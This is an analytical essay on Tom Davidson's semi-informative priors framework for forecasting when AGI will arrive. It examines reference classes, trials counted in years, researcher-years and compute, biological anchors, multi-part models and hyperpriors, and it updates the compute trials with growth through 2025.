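People who want governments to spend more on AI often call for a new Manhattan Project or Apollo programme. Martin, a historian of science, and Halina, a philosopher of science, object that such comparisons borrow a famous project's authority and its "implications of success". A forecaster who asks how long projects like Apollo take has already excluded projects that governments cancelled, such as the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the US Congress abandoned in 1993 after its cost had risen to $12 billion.

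Besides the state of the science, Martin and Halina describe four ways the Manhattan Project differed from AI research. Its engineers faced well-defined problems, such as separating enough uranium-235 and getting plutonium to detonate properly, and after the first test everybody knew they had succeeded, whereas researchers still disagree about what would count as AGI. The war brought an unusual number of the world's experts together under military control. The government spent about $30 billion in today's money on a single coordinated effort. The scientists also feared that Germany would get a bomb first.

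The comparison of budgets is out of date because it was made when no AI project came near the Manhattan Project's cost. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion that year, though that money is spread across rival companies with different aims. The state of the science matters more for a forecast, because a large budget raises the chance of success much more when engineers already know the principles.

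Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal while people argued about its form and who should control it. Davidson's list includes both the atomic bomb and electrification. If the bomb's fifteen years were the median wait for AGI, the first-trial probability would be 1/16 and the forecast for 2036 would be 17%. Using electrification's eighty years instead gives 1/81 and 10%. The starting probabilities differ by a factor of five, but updating on 64 years without AGI brings the forecasts much closer together. Removing the bomb from Davidson's list has little effect on the median, which rises from 75 years to 77.5.

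### Technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020

Davidson checks his method by considering other ambitious technologies that serious fields are pursuing, since the same reasoning should give them the same chance as AGI. Suppose that in 2020 researchers were trying to build ten transformative technologies. If the method implied that several of them would arrive within ten years, that would be far more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced, and the method would not be trustworthy for AGI either.

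Davidson expects fewer than 0.5 of the ten milestones to be reached in a decade, so each has less than a 5% chance on average. From this he derives an upper bound of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. A stricter assumption of fewer than 0.25 gives 1/300. If all ten fields were just starting, the conversion formula would give tighter upper bounds of about 1/190 and 1/390. Davidson's bounds would be right for fields that had already failed for about ninety years, because those failures would have lowered their chances for the coming decade. For younger fields, the bounds should be tighter than his.

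Davidson considers this class highly relevant in principle but gives it little weight, because applying it requires several doubtful assumptions. For example, the answer depends on how many technologies one counts as transformative. If there were twenty such efforts rather than ten, each would have to be half as likely to succeed. He concludes that first-trial probabilities above 1/100 might lead to implausible predictions elsewhere, but he found no good argument of this kind against lower ones.

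### Developments that transformed work and society

AGI could automate nearly all the thinking people do for a living, and few technologies have changed work on that scale. Davidson finds two good candidates: the Neolithic Revolution, in which people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two such events in 10,000 years average one every 5,000 years, which would make AGI look extremely unlikely in any given year.

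Davidson assumes that the chance of a transformative development in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, as he does when weighting the years before 1956. This raises the chance of any transformative development in a modern year from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 130. The chance of AGI must be lower, because the next such development might be something else.

The adjustment for progress raises the annual chance nearly fortyfold, so it affects the answer far more than the choice of historical events does. Two events are too few to establish whether the chance rises in proportion to progress. If it rises more slowly, the upper bound should be lower than 1/130.

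Davidson gives this class some weight because he thinks the size of a technology's impact is relevant to how hard it is to develop. The class also quantifies the common objection that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. Its weakness is that it has few examples, and it may have none if AGI would change society more than farming or industry did.

*The next technological revolution could come this century*, which its author describes as a quickly written note, adds the rise of *Homo sapiens* to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It concludes that the historical record is consistent with another revolution this century, and with one that takes only a few years. This claim is modest because three events give only two intervals to reason from. The first interval, from the first humans to farming, lasted hundreds of thousands of years, and the second, from farming to industry,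 lasted roughly ten thousand. A forecaster who expects the intervals to keep shrinking will predict the next revolution far sooner than one who takes their average.

### Mathematical conjectures

If AGI depends on a single deep insight, such as a new kind of algorithm, the history of mathematics could be informative, since mathematicians may work on a conjecture for decades before somebody finds the decisive idea. AI Impacts, a research group, examined how long notable conjectures take to resolve, without deliberately choosing hard ones. Davidson reports its finding that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research.

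Davidson uses 1/170 as the first-trial probability, which gives a forecast of about 6% for AGI by 2036 and 25% by 2100. He considers the data on mathematical conjectures better than those for any other class. A conjecture has a precise statement, and mathematicians can usually agree on whether somebody has proved or disproved it. The probability also covers unsolved conjectures, which avoids judging difficulty only from solved ones.

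The forecast may still count failures twice. The 1/170 figure describes open conjectures, some of which may have been open for a long time. If the chance is about the same however old a conjecture is, the forecaster should not lower it again for the 64 years since 1956. A constant chance of 1/170 a year gives 9% over sixteen years rather than 6%. The 6% forecast is right only if 1/170 is the chance in a conjecture's first year and the chance falls afterwards.

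Davidson nevertheless treats the class of mathematical conjectures as the least informative, because he doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem. A mathematician can sometimes settle a conjecture alone with pen and paper, whereas AGI may require many separate advances and a lot of computing power.

### How Davidson arrives at 1/300

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
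|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies pursued by a serious field | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Transformative developments | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Technologies under way in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson combines these figures by judgement because he did not find a formula useful. He thinks the first-trial probability should be between 1/1000 and 1/100 and leans towards the higher end. If he had to choose one number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify. Those two limits correspond to forecasts of about 0.5% and 12% for 2036.

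Davidson has another reason to avoid starting probabilities far above 1/100. A forecaster should give some initial probability to AGI being impossible. If she also expects that AGI, if possible, will take only a few decades, 64 years of failure will make her much more confident that it is impossible. Davidson does not think the lack of AGI by 2020 justifies such a large change.

The bottom of his range comes only from the list of successful technologies, because no other class supplies a lower bound. The limits near the top come from the two classes about transformative technologies, one of which he considers only weakly informative. The central figure is the same as his conservative estimate from the list, and is also close to the geometric mean of the range's endpoints. A single judgement about how far to discount past successes therefore largely determines the central forecast.

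Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak". In each case, he lacked good data, was unsure how relevant the reference class was, or both. He thinks a reasonable person could multiply or divide his figures by three, perhaps more. He chose these classes because he could derive somewhat meaningful numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant to AGI, and he spent most of the project on the framework rather than on collecting data.

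Davidson argues that several weak arguments can together narrow the range even if none is convincing alone. That works best when their errors are unrelated. Here the errors may be related, because one person interpreted all the evidence and two of the four reference classes assume that transformative technologies will remain fairly rare. Someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept either of the limits near 1/100.

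### Vague classes and the reviewers' alternatives

Davidson admits that words such as "ambitious", "serious" and "high impact" leave the boundaries of his classes vague. A forecaster can use that vagueness to get the AGI date she wants, either an early one by counting only well-funded modern fields as serious or a late one by including every old goal that attracted a few scientists. Epoch AI warns that the choice of classes makes a very large difference to the final result.

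In response, Davidson says he tried to include some classes that raise the estimate and some that lower it. He also published a tool that lets readers enter their own values. Two forecasters can use it to find out whether they disagree about the starting probability or about something else, but not to determine which of them is right.

The choice of classes also determines whether the method can distinguish one goal from another. A forecast for a grandmaster-level chess program should differ from one for AGI, but the formulas give different results only if their inputs differ. Davidson notes that the class of transformative developments would be unsuitable for a chess program. For superintelligent AI, he would give less weight to the class of feasible technologies. He expects such judgements to differ between very different goals but doubts that small changes in the definition of AGI would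 alter them.

Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including one made up of very hard ancient ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, foretelling the future, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved only the last. One success among six in about 7,000 years gives a first-trial probability of roughly 1/35,000. Weighting the years by technological progress, as Davidson did for early start dates, makes the period equivalent to about 200 modern years and raises the probability to about 1/1000. That is the bottom of his range, so even this class need not lead to a negligible probability. The calculation is very rough, since the choice of six ambitions is arbitrary and one more success would more than double the figure.

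Davidson gives some reasons to treat AGI differently from these ambitions when he answers the objection that his framework would assign too much probability to bizarre events, such as somebody finding the philosopher's stone. He replies that no serious research field is looking for the stone, that people searched for it for centuries without success, and that it is more likely to be impossible. Human beings, by contrast, show that general intelligence can exist. For goals with visible warning signs, he would forecast when the signs will appear. Nobody is about to settle Mars, for example, so he would ask when there will be clear signs of a coming settlement.

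The reviewers also suggested looking at hard business problems, which might suit AGI better now that companies do much of the research. Another of their suggestions was to measure the time between a technology's conception and its realisation. One example was computers, from Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, to Alan Turing, who described the theory of a universal computing machine in 1936. If that century were the median wait, the first-trial probability would be about 1/100. But hardly anyone worked on such machines for much of that time, and Davidson counts only years of sustained effort. Leaving out the idle years would shorten the wait and raise the first-trial probability above 1/100.

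## Counting research effort and computing power instead of years

Davidson leaves idle years out of his count but gives every working year the same weight, whether ten people are doing the research or twenty thousand. That is a poor measure of effort for a field growing as fast as AI. If the total amount of AI research ever done rises by 11% a year, the 2036 total would be more than five times the 2020 total, and about four-fifths of it would have been done in those sixteen years. Counting by calendar year gives them only 16 trials out of 80.

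Davidson therefore repeats the forecast with two other kinds of trial. One is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, where a researcher-year is one person's work for a year. The other is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation, or compute, that anyone has used to develop an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute.

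### Why a trial is a percentage rise

Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is one trial, and so is going from 100,000 to 101,000. One person's work therefore counts for less as the total grows. Davidson derives this from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δLAᵠ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is a positive constant. Earlier discoveries make researchers more productive if the exponent φ is above 0, and make new ideas harder to find if it is below 0.

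To see how technology depends on total research, first divide both sides by Aᵠ:

A⁻ᵠ × dA/dt = δL.

Then add up both sides over time. The number of researchers, added up over the years, is the total of researcher-years, R. As long as φ is less than 1, the result is

A¹⁻ᵠ/(1 − φ) = δR.

Solving for A gives

A = kRᵐ, where m = 1/(1 − φ) and k is a constant.

A 1% rise in R therefore multiplies A by 1.01ᵐ, however much research people have already done. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2 and the level of technology rises by 2.01%. Davidson assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so the chance is also the same for every 1% rise in R.

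There is good historical evidence that φ is less than 1. If φ were exactly 1, technology would grow at rate δL, so doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. But during the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate.

The assumption about A is more open to dispute. An alternative is to give each equal absolute rise in technology the same chance of producing AGI, but then every successive 1% rise would be more likely to produce it than the last. It seems to Davidson that striking breakthroughs do not become more frequent in this way. He also wants the forecast to reflect uncertainty about whether AGI needs ten, a thousand or a million times as much research, and treating each 1% rise as a trial spreads the probability over that range.

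He tried treating each researcher-year as one trial and found the results unreasonable. If the field grows exponentially, the rule makes AGI much more likely to arrive after about 50 years of research than after 30 or 70, though nothing known in 1956 singled out that period. The probability of AGI in the following year would also be just as high after a thousand years of growing, unsuccessful effort.

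Trials defined as percentage increases in total research can't start from zero, because any rise from zero is infinitely large in percentage terms. Davidson therefore assumes that a little AI research took place before 1956 and that the total was already growing at its long-run rate. With 11% growth, this implies that by 1956 the field had already done almost ten years' work at that year's rate. The assumption is artificial, but changing it has little effect on the result. If the field had done only one year's work, there would be about 230 more failed trials, and the forecast for 2036 would fall from 8% to about 7%.

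### From calendar years to researcher-years

The new trials need their own first-trial probability. Davidson derives it from his calendar-year figure of 1/300, though data on how many researcher-years past projects needed would be ideal. The 1/300 figure came from past research fields, so he reasons that it suits a field that grows at a typical rate. Both kinds of trial should then give the same forecast if AI research grew at that rate, and the new trials should give a higher one if it grows faster.

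For the typical growth rate, Davidson uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. If each trial is a 1% increase in research effort, a year of 4.3% growth contains about 4.2 trials. With one-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median wait is 299 years. That equals about 1,265 of the 1% trials, so the new first-trial probability is about 1/1,266.

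AI research grows by about 11% a year on Davidson's central estimate, which gives 10.5 trials a year. There were then about 671 failed trials from 1956 to 2020, and another 168 will follow by 2036. With one virtual success, as in the calendar-year formula, the probability of success is the number of future trials divided by the sum of the median wait, the failed trials and the future trials:

168/(1,265 + 671 + 168) = 8.0%.

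Each year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in a typical field. The forecast rises by a smaller factor, because past failures also count for more. The 20% cap from the calendar-year count still applies, however fast the field grows.

The table gives Davidson's forecasts for AGI by 2036 at different growth rates, assuming that each rate holds for the whole period from 1956.

| Yearly growth in researcher-years | Starting at 1/1000 per year | Starting at 1/300 per year | Starting at 1/100 per year |
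|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| 7% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% |
| 11% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% |
| 16% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% |
| 21% | 5.3% | 11% | 16% |
| For comparison: calendar-year trials | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% |

Neither growth rate is well established. None of Davidson's sources directly reported how fast the number of AI researchers was growing. His highest estimate, 21% a year, came from attendance at the largest AI conferences from 2011 to 2018. His lowest, 3% a year, came from AI publications over the decade to 2019 in data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Davidson preferred the AI Index 2019, in which the number of peer-reviewed papers grew by an average of 11.4% a year over twenty years. But paper counts may overstate growth in the number of researchers, because each researcher may publish more than before.

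The typical growth rate matters just as much. The 4.3% figure is for American research as a whole, and large, slow-growing fields may pull it below the rate of many smaller ones. When Davidson instead uses 8.6%, at the high end of the individual fields in his source, the central forecast drops to 5.1%. (The appendix table with these results is mistakenly headed 4.3%.) The right figure would be the average growth rate of the fields behind the 1/300, which he did not measure. If those fields also grew unusually fast, some of the rise from 4% to 8% comes from counting the same growth twice.

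A sudden increase in hiring also takes time to affect the forecast. Davidson gives the example of a field whose workforce grew by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% afterwards. The total of researcher-years already includes decades of work, so its annual growth rises only gradually from 11% towards 16%, and the number of trials per year rises with it.

### Compute trials and the exchange rate with research

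A compute trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to train a model, so models that don't exceed the previous record don't count. Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute used in AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast. Epoch AI points out that this definition relies on the assumption that growth in training compute is a key driver of AI progress. The growth model is the same as before, but with the largest amount of training compute so far in place of total researcher-years.

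Davidson starts the count at the compute that one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by eleven factors of ten. The largest known training run was for GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $4.6 million. Cheaper compute and higher spending together amount to about 17.7 factors of ten. Each 1% increase counts as a trial, and a tenfold increase contains about 231 of them, so there had been roughly 4,090 failed trials. (One of his notes gives the fall in price as 13.5 factors of ten, which would imply about 4,670 failed trials.) The one-dollar starting point is arbitrary, but starting at $100 would raise the forecasts by only about two percentage points.

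Davidson introduces an exchange rate, X, to find the first-trial probability. One doubling of total researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as X doublings of the largest training compute, so a high X means that each doubling of compute contributes little.

Davidson estimates X from an OpenAI study of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 doublings. If research grew by 11% a year, total researcher-years doubled about once in that time, so one doubling of research was equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute. He uses X = 5 as his central value.

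The estimate relies on a single test, and Davidson notes that it may be too low because such a comparison misses some of researchers' contributions, such as discovering new designs. He admits that it also bends his rule against using details of AI research. A high X is compatible with the common view that compute has driven recent progress, because rapid doublings can add up to a large effect even if each one has a small effect.

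To estimate how large training runs will be by 2036, Davidson also assumes that the price of compute falls another hundredfold and considers two levels of spending on the largest run, $100 million on a cautious path and $100 billion on an aggressive one. The report's table for the aggressive path is mislabeled "$100 million", but the text and results make clear that it means $100 billion. The largest run would use about 3.3 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 on the cautious path and about 6.3 on the aggressive path.

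| First-trial probability per year | $100 million, X = 1 | $100 million, X = 5 | $100 million, X = 10 | $100 billion, X = 1 | $100 billion, X = 5 | $100 billion, X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 15% | 11% | 8.7% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 13% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |
| 1/1000 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 15% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| 1/3000 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.58% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

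At 1/300 and X = 5, the average of the two paths is about 10%. A forecaster who starts at 1/3000 gets about 0.5% when counting calendar years, but even she gets 8% if she sets X at 1 and expects spending of $100 billion. The choice of X matters most to people who start out sceptical. On the aggressive path, it changes the forecast by a factor of about seven at 1/3000 but less than two at 1/100.

### The biological anchors

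Davidson's other way of choosing the first-trial probability starts from the computation that nature used to produce intelligence. His colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that matching the human brain's performance would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. From this and an estimate by Cotra, Davidson gets three amounts:

- about 10²¹ FLOP to run a brain-sized system for two weeks, which he takes as the least that developers would need to test and debug an AGI;
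- about 10²⁴ FLOP for the computation in a human brain from birth to the age of 30;
- about 10⁴¹ FLOP for the computation in the nervous systems of animals over the whole of evolution.

The "lifetime anchor" starts from one dollar of compute in 1956 and gives AGI a 50% chance by the time training compute reaches 10²⁴ FLOP. The "evolution anchor" assumes AGI was impossible below 10²¹ FLOP, so it starts there and gives a 50% chance by 10⁴¹ FLOP. Davidson does not literally believe either hypothesis, but includes them because their results are broadly similar to the exchange rate's.

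The evolution anchor gives a higher forecast than the lifetime anchor (13% against 8.9% on the cautious path), although it requires vastly more compute. The start dates explain the difference. GPT-3 was only about 2.5 factors of ten above the evolution anchor's starting point of 10²¹ FLOP, so there are few failures to count under that anchor, compared with more than seventeen factors of ten of them under the lifetime anchor.

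A forecaster could also combine the late start at 10²¹ with the 50% point at 10²⁴, which would give a 30–50% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this combination because it would put half the probability into a narrow range based on two speculative estimates.

He also considers a model outside the semi-informative framework, for someone who is fairly sure that AGI will need between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. It uses a log-uniform distribution, which gives each factor of ten within those limits the same probability. The usual update rule handles an upper limit badly because it always leaves a long tail of probability above the limit. To be 90% sure of success between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOP under that rule, for example, one would have to put more than half the probability below 10²³.

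Davidson assigns a 20% chance to AGI needing more than 10⁴¹ FLOP and spreads the other 80% evenly over the twenty factors of ten between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, which gives each one 4%. Ruling out the factors of ten already covered by 2020 raises this to about 4.5%. The cautious path covers another 3.3 factors of ten, so it gives a probability of 3.3 × 4.5%, or 15%. The aggressive path gives just under 29%.

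| Way of setting the odds | $100 million by 2036 | $100 billion by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, 1/300 and X = 5 | 7.0% | 13% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution anchor | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Davidson weights the four rows and the two spending paths equally, which gives his central estimate of 15%. The evolution anchor and the log-uniform model both start at 10²¹ FLOP, so half the weight is on a very recent start. Those two average about 20%, compared with about 11% for the two that start in 1956. Epoch AI's guide presents the 15% as if all four rows started in 1956, so readers can't see how much of the increase comes from discarding earlier failures.

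The number of virtual successes also matters more with these trials than with calendar years, because there have been more failures. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the central researcher-year forecast from 7.9% to 5.8% and the high one from 15% to 8.8%. Starting the researcher-year count in 2000 raises the high forecast to 25%. Davidson gives both changes some weight and treats them as roughly cancelling out, although the compute estimate drops to 13% in one of his later tables. He then averages the forecasts from the three kinds of trial.

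### How compute grew after 2020

Davidson called the $100 million path conservative because spending on the largest training runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. The path proved far too slow. By one estimate, training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The calculations below apply Davidson's rules to that estimate, but are not his own.

Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3, an increase of 3.2 factors of ten. The cautious path reaches about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2036, 3.3 factors of ten above GPT-3. On a log scale, developers had therefore covered about 97% of a sixteen-year path in about five years. If the compute estimate for Grok 4 is twice the true figure, they had covered 87%, and if it is half the true figure, they had already passed the level the path reaches in 2036.

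Growth was also faster than on the aggressive path, which would have reached Grok 4's compute in about 2028 at a steady pace. Davidson's overall forecast assumed spending of $1 billion by 2036, and Grok 4 was about three-quarters of the way along that path.

If the price of compute had fallen steadily towards Davidson's hundredfold drop, it would have been about four times lower in 2025 than in 2020. Starting from the price of GPT-3's compute, Grok 4's training would then have cost about $1.8 billion on this estimate. For the cost to stay within $100 million, the price would have had to fall by a factor of 77 in five years. This does not establish what xAI paid, but either spending must have risen or the price of compute must have fallen much faster than on the cautious path.

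The growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 adds about 750 trials to the earlier 4,090. Grok 4 was not AGI by Davidson's definition, so all 750 count as failures. With one virtual success and trials counted from 1956, the chance of success in those trials under the rule could have been at most about 15%, since 750/(4,090 + 750) is 15.5% and any realistic first-trial probability lowers it. The four ways of setting the odds gave the following chances.

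| Way of setting the odds | Chance of AGI between GPT-3's compute and Grok 4's |
|---|---|
| Exchange rate, 1/300 and X = 5 | 7% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8% |
| Evolution anchor | 13% |
| Log-uniform | 14% |

The absence of AGI at Grok 4's level of compute is therefore only weak evidence against any of these anchors. Grok 4 used about 500 times the compute of a human brain's first thirty years, yet someone applying the lifetime anchor in 1956 would have given AGI only a 53% chance of arriving by that level of compute.

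The failures only slightly change the chance of success during the next tenfold increase in compute. The chance falls from 2.2% to 2.0% with the exchange rate, and from 4.3% to 3.7% with the evolution anchor. It rises from 4.4% to 5.2% with the log-uniform model, because each failure rules out part of a limited range and makes success in the rest more likely.

The forecast for 2036 changes much more, because it depends on how much growth is still to come. At 1/300 and X = 5, the cautious path now gives a 0.2% chance of AGI by 2036, since it allows almost no further growth in compute. The aggressive path gives about 6%, roughly half its original figure. Anyone using compute trials today therefore needs a new forecast of training compute to get a useful probability for 2036.

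## Milestones with several parts, and weighing rival assumptions

The model gives every trial the same unknown chance of producing AGI, whether a trial is a calendar year or a 1% rise in compute. A critic in an online discussion of the method found this so unreasonable that he called the resulting prior useless. If the chance never changes, a failed attempt leaves a field no closer to success, whereas researchers actually accumulate tools, knowledge and partial results. He also doubted that anyone could identify a "first trial", or that its chance of success could indicate the chances of all the later ones.

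### The constant-chance objection

In discussing the light bulb, a defender of the model pointed out that Thomas Edison tried thousands of plant materials as filaments before carbonised cotton worked, so each test was rather like a lottery ticket. The critic replied that Edison came late in the bulb's development. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric bulb however long they tried. Humphry Davy produced an incandescent light early in the nineteenth century, and the first patent came some forty years before Edison's. On this account, the chance was zero for most of history and rose steeply once the materials and theory were ready. A constant chance may therefore fit Edison's search for a filament but not the whole history of electric lighting.

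In a forecast that starts in 1956, when AI research began, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives AGI a 0.33% chance of arriving in 1957 and a 0.23% chance of arriving in 2021. This makes 1957 the most likely year. Davidson accepts that this is unrealistic and that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. The absolute error is small, since the model assigns only about 1% to the first three years combined.

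One remedy is to start counting later, say in 1966. Davidson finds this only partly satisfactory, because the real chance would have risen gradually and not jumped from zero in a single year. His main reply, which he also developed in answer to Hájek and Strasser, is to stop treating the trials as a description of research. One can instead read the model as a direct statement of belief about how much effort AGI will take. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI arrives in the nth unit of effort, as judged at the start, is

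(N − 1)/((N + n − 2)(N + n − 1)).

Mathematicians call this a beta-geometric distribution. It falls off roughly as 1/n² once n is large, which leaves a good deal of probability for very long efforts. Someone can hold such a belief without thinking that research is a series of lottery draws, but Davidson concedes that without the draws there is no particular reason to choose this curve over another.

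He therefore argues that the forecast depends mainly on how hard one thought AGI was at the start, how much one learns from the failures and how fast the inputs will grow, and very little on the choice of curve. If the first three stay fixed, he expects any other reasonable curve to change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two. He calls his detailed case for this "a weak argument" and lists eleven other distributions he had looked at only briefly.

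He makes a mistake when he checks his model against a flat curve, in which every year after 1956 has the same probability as the first. For a first-trial probability of 1/100, he gives the flat curve's forecast for AGI by 2036 as 16%, against 8.9% for his own model. But 16% is the probability, as of 1956, that AGI arrives between 2021 and 2036. The flat curve puts 64% on the years through 2020, so the probability given no AGI by then is 16/36, or 44%. At 1/300 the corrected figure is 6.8%, against 4.2% for his model, which is still within a factor of two.

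The 44% is consistent with Davidson's claim, which is about curves that agree on how hard AGI is. The flat curve at 1/100 is more optimistic about AGI than his model. Seen from 1956, it gives an 80% chance of success by 2036, whereas his model gives 45%. One still has to decide what the curves should agree on, such as the chance of success in the first year or in the first century, and that decision matters a great deal.

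### AGI as a set of independent parts

Davidson also tries a model that treats AGI as a milestone with several parts. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that, by 2036, physicists will have a unified theory, an astronaut will have stood on Mars and builders will have finished a tower over a kilometre high. The natural approach is to forecast each event separately and multiply the results. AGI may be similar, because it has to drive, teach and give business advice, and it may need separate breakthroughs in memory, planning and learning from few examples.

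In the conjunctive model, AGI consists of k independent parts, which researchers can complete in any order. Each part has its own prior with the same inputs. With one virtual success, the chance of completing all of them within m years is

[m/(N − 1 + m)]ᵏ.

If each part had a 1/300 chance of success in its first year, requiring even two parts would cut the chance of AGI within a century from 25% to about 6%. Davidson keeps the hundred-year total at 25%, because he had already allowed for AGI having many parts when he chose 1/300. He therefore raises each part's first-year chance to about 1/100 if there are two parts, about 1/17 if there are ten, and 42% if there are a hundred.

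The bottom row of the table gives Davidson's results, and the other rows follow from the formula.

| Chance of AGI | 1 part | 2 parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1966, seen from 1956 | 3.2% | 0.8% | Under 0.001% |
| By 2020, seen from 1956 | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| By 2056, seen from 1956 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| By 2036, given none by 2020 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |

Even assuming a hundred parts raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 6.9%. The forecast rises because researchers are very unlikely to complete a hundred parts in the first ten years. If the total probability for the century has to stay at 25%, more of it must then fall in later decades, which include the years from 2021 to 2036. The absence of AGI by 2020 is also less surprising under this model, so it lowers the forecast for later years by less.

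This result depends on holding fixed the probability of success within the first hundred years. If we instead fix the five-hundred-year probability at 63%, as in the single-part model, going from one part to a hundred lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the same change lowers it from 1.5% to about 0.1%. Davidson notes that this can produce a very low forecast, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that AGI had a negligible chance within a century. He prefers to fix the hundred-year probability because he was thinking about the first fifty and hundred years when he chose a first-trial probability of 1/300. His evidence on past projects is also little guide to what happens after five centuries.

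Epoch AI lists the assumption of a constant chance of success among the method's weaknesses and credits the conjunctive model with relaxing it. The model does relax it for AGI as a whole, but still assumes a constant unknown chance for each part, so the critic could raise the same objection there.

### Parts that must come in order

In the sequential model, researchers must finish each step before starting the next, and can finish at most one per trial. This model is closer to the development of the light bulb, where nobody could test filaments usefully before there was a reliable supply of current. The model has no simple formula, so Davidson simulated it. If the total probability of success over a hundred years stays fixed, early success is even less likely than in the conjunctive model and later success more likely. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtakes that of the ordinary model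 after about fifty years, and from then on the two differ by at most a factor of about two.

Davidson would reject a sequence of steps so long that AGI could not have arrived by 2020, since he does not think anyone in 1956 could have known that. He did not model uncertainty about the number of steps, or the possibility of several routes to AGI. One of his academic reviewers thought the order of events deserved more attention. If AGI takes three breakthroughs, a forecaster should recalculate the inputs after each one. The odds could also change if a government were hostile to AI research, or if a country attacked a rival to stop it from getting AGI first.

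### When the unfinished parts are known

These variants stay close to the ordinary model because they use only the fact that AGI as a whole is incomplete, not how many parts remain. If AGI has three parts that each start at 1/60, the chance of completing all three within a century is again about 25%. By the end of 2020, each part has a 52% chance of being complete. Given that at least one is not, there is a 45% chance that only one remains, 42% that two remain and 13% that all three do.

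The forecast for 2036 is then 5.8%, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the case where only one part remains. If the forecaster learns that all three parts are still open, each has a 12% chance of completion by 2036, and the chance of completing all three is 0.15%. This information alone lowers her forecast by a factor of almost forty.

Davidson gives a similar example with Laplace's rule, which gives each part a much higher probability of being completed. He assumes researchers have worked on every remaining part since 1956.

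| Independent parts still open in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

If three parts remain open and each has a 20% chance, the forecast is below 1%. It would be the same if there had been a thousand parts in 1956 and researchers had since completed 997 of them, because under independence those successes give no reason to expect the last three to be easy. Most people would draw some lesson from the 997 successes, though it is not obvious which. They might suggest that the field is good at solving such problems, or the last three might remain because they are the hardest.

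A single advance might also complete several parts at once. If it would complete all three, the chance is back to 20%. The low figure therefore applies only if the things AI systems cannot yet do have separate causes. Davidson keeps this version out of his main forecast because it requires a judgement about the state of AI research, which his prior deliberately excludes.

### Averaging over update rules

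A forecaster who cannot decide between update rules can give each one a weight and average their forecasts accordingly. The weights should then change as evidence comes in. An update rule under which AGI was likely by 2020 should lose weight relative to one under which it was unlikely, because AGI did not arrive by then. Statisticians call the set of weights a hyperprior, because it is a prior over priors.

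Suppose that she gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, with calendar-year trials from 1956 and one virtual success. The chance of 64 failures in a row is 99/163, or 61%, under the more optimistic rule, and 999/1063, or 94%, under the other. She multiplies each weight by the chance that its rule gave to what happened, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

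0.5 × 0.61 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47, which become 39% and 61%.

The two rules give forecasts of 8.9% and 1.5% for 2036. With equal weights the average would be 5.2%, and with the new weights it is 4.4%. The correction is larger when one of the rules is very optimistic. If she starts with equal weights on 1/10 and 1/100, the weight on 1/10 drops to 17% and the forecast falls from 13% to 10%.

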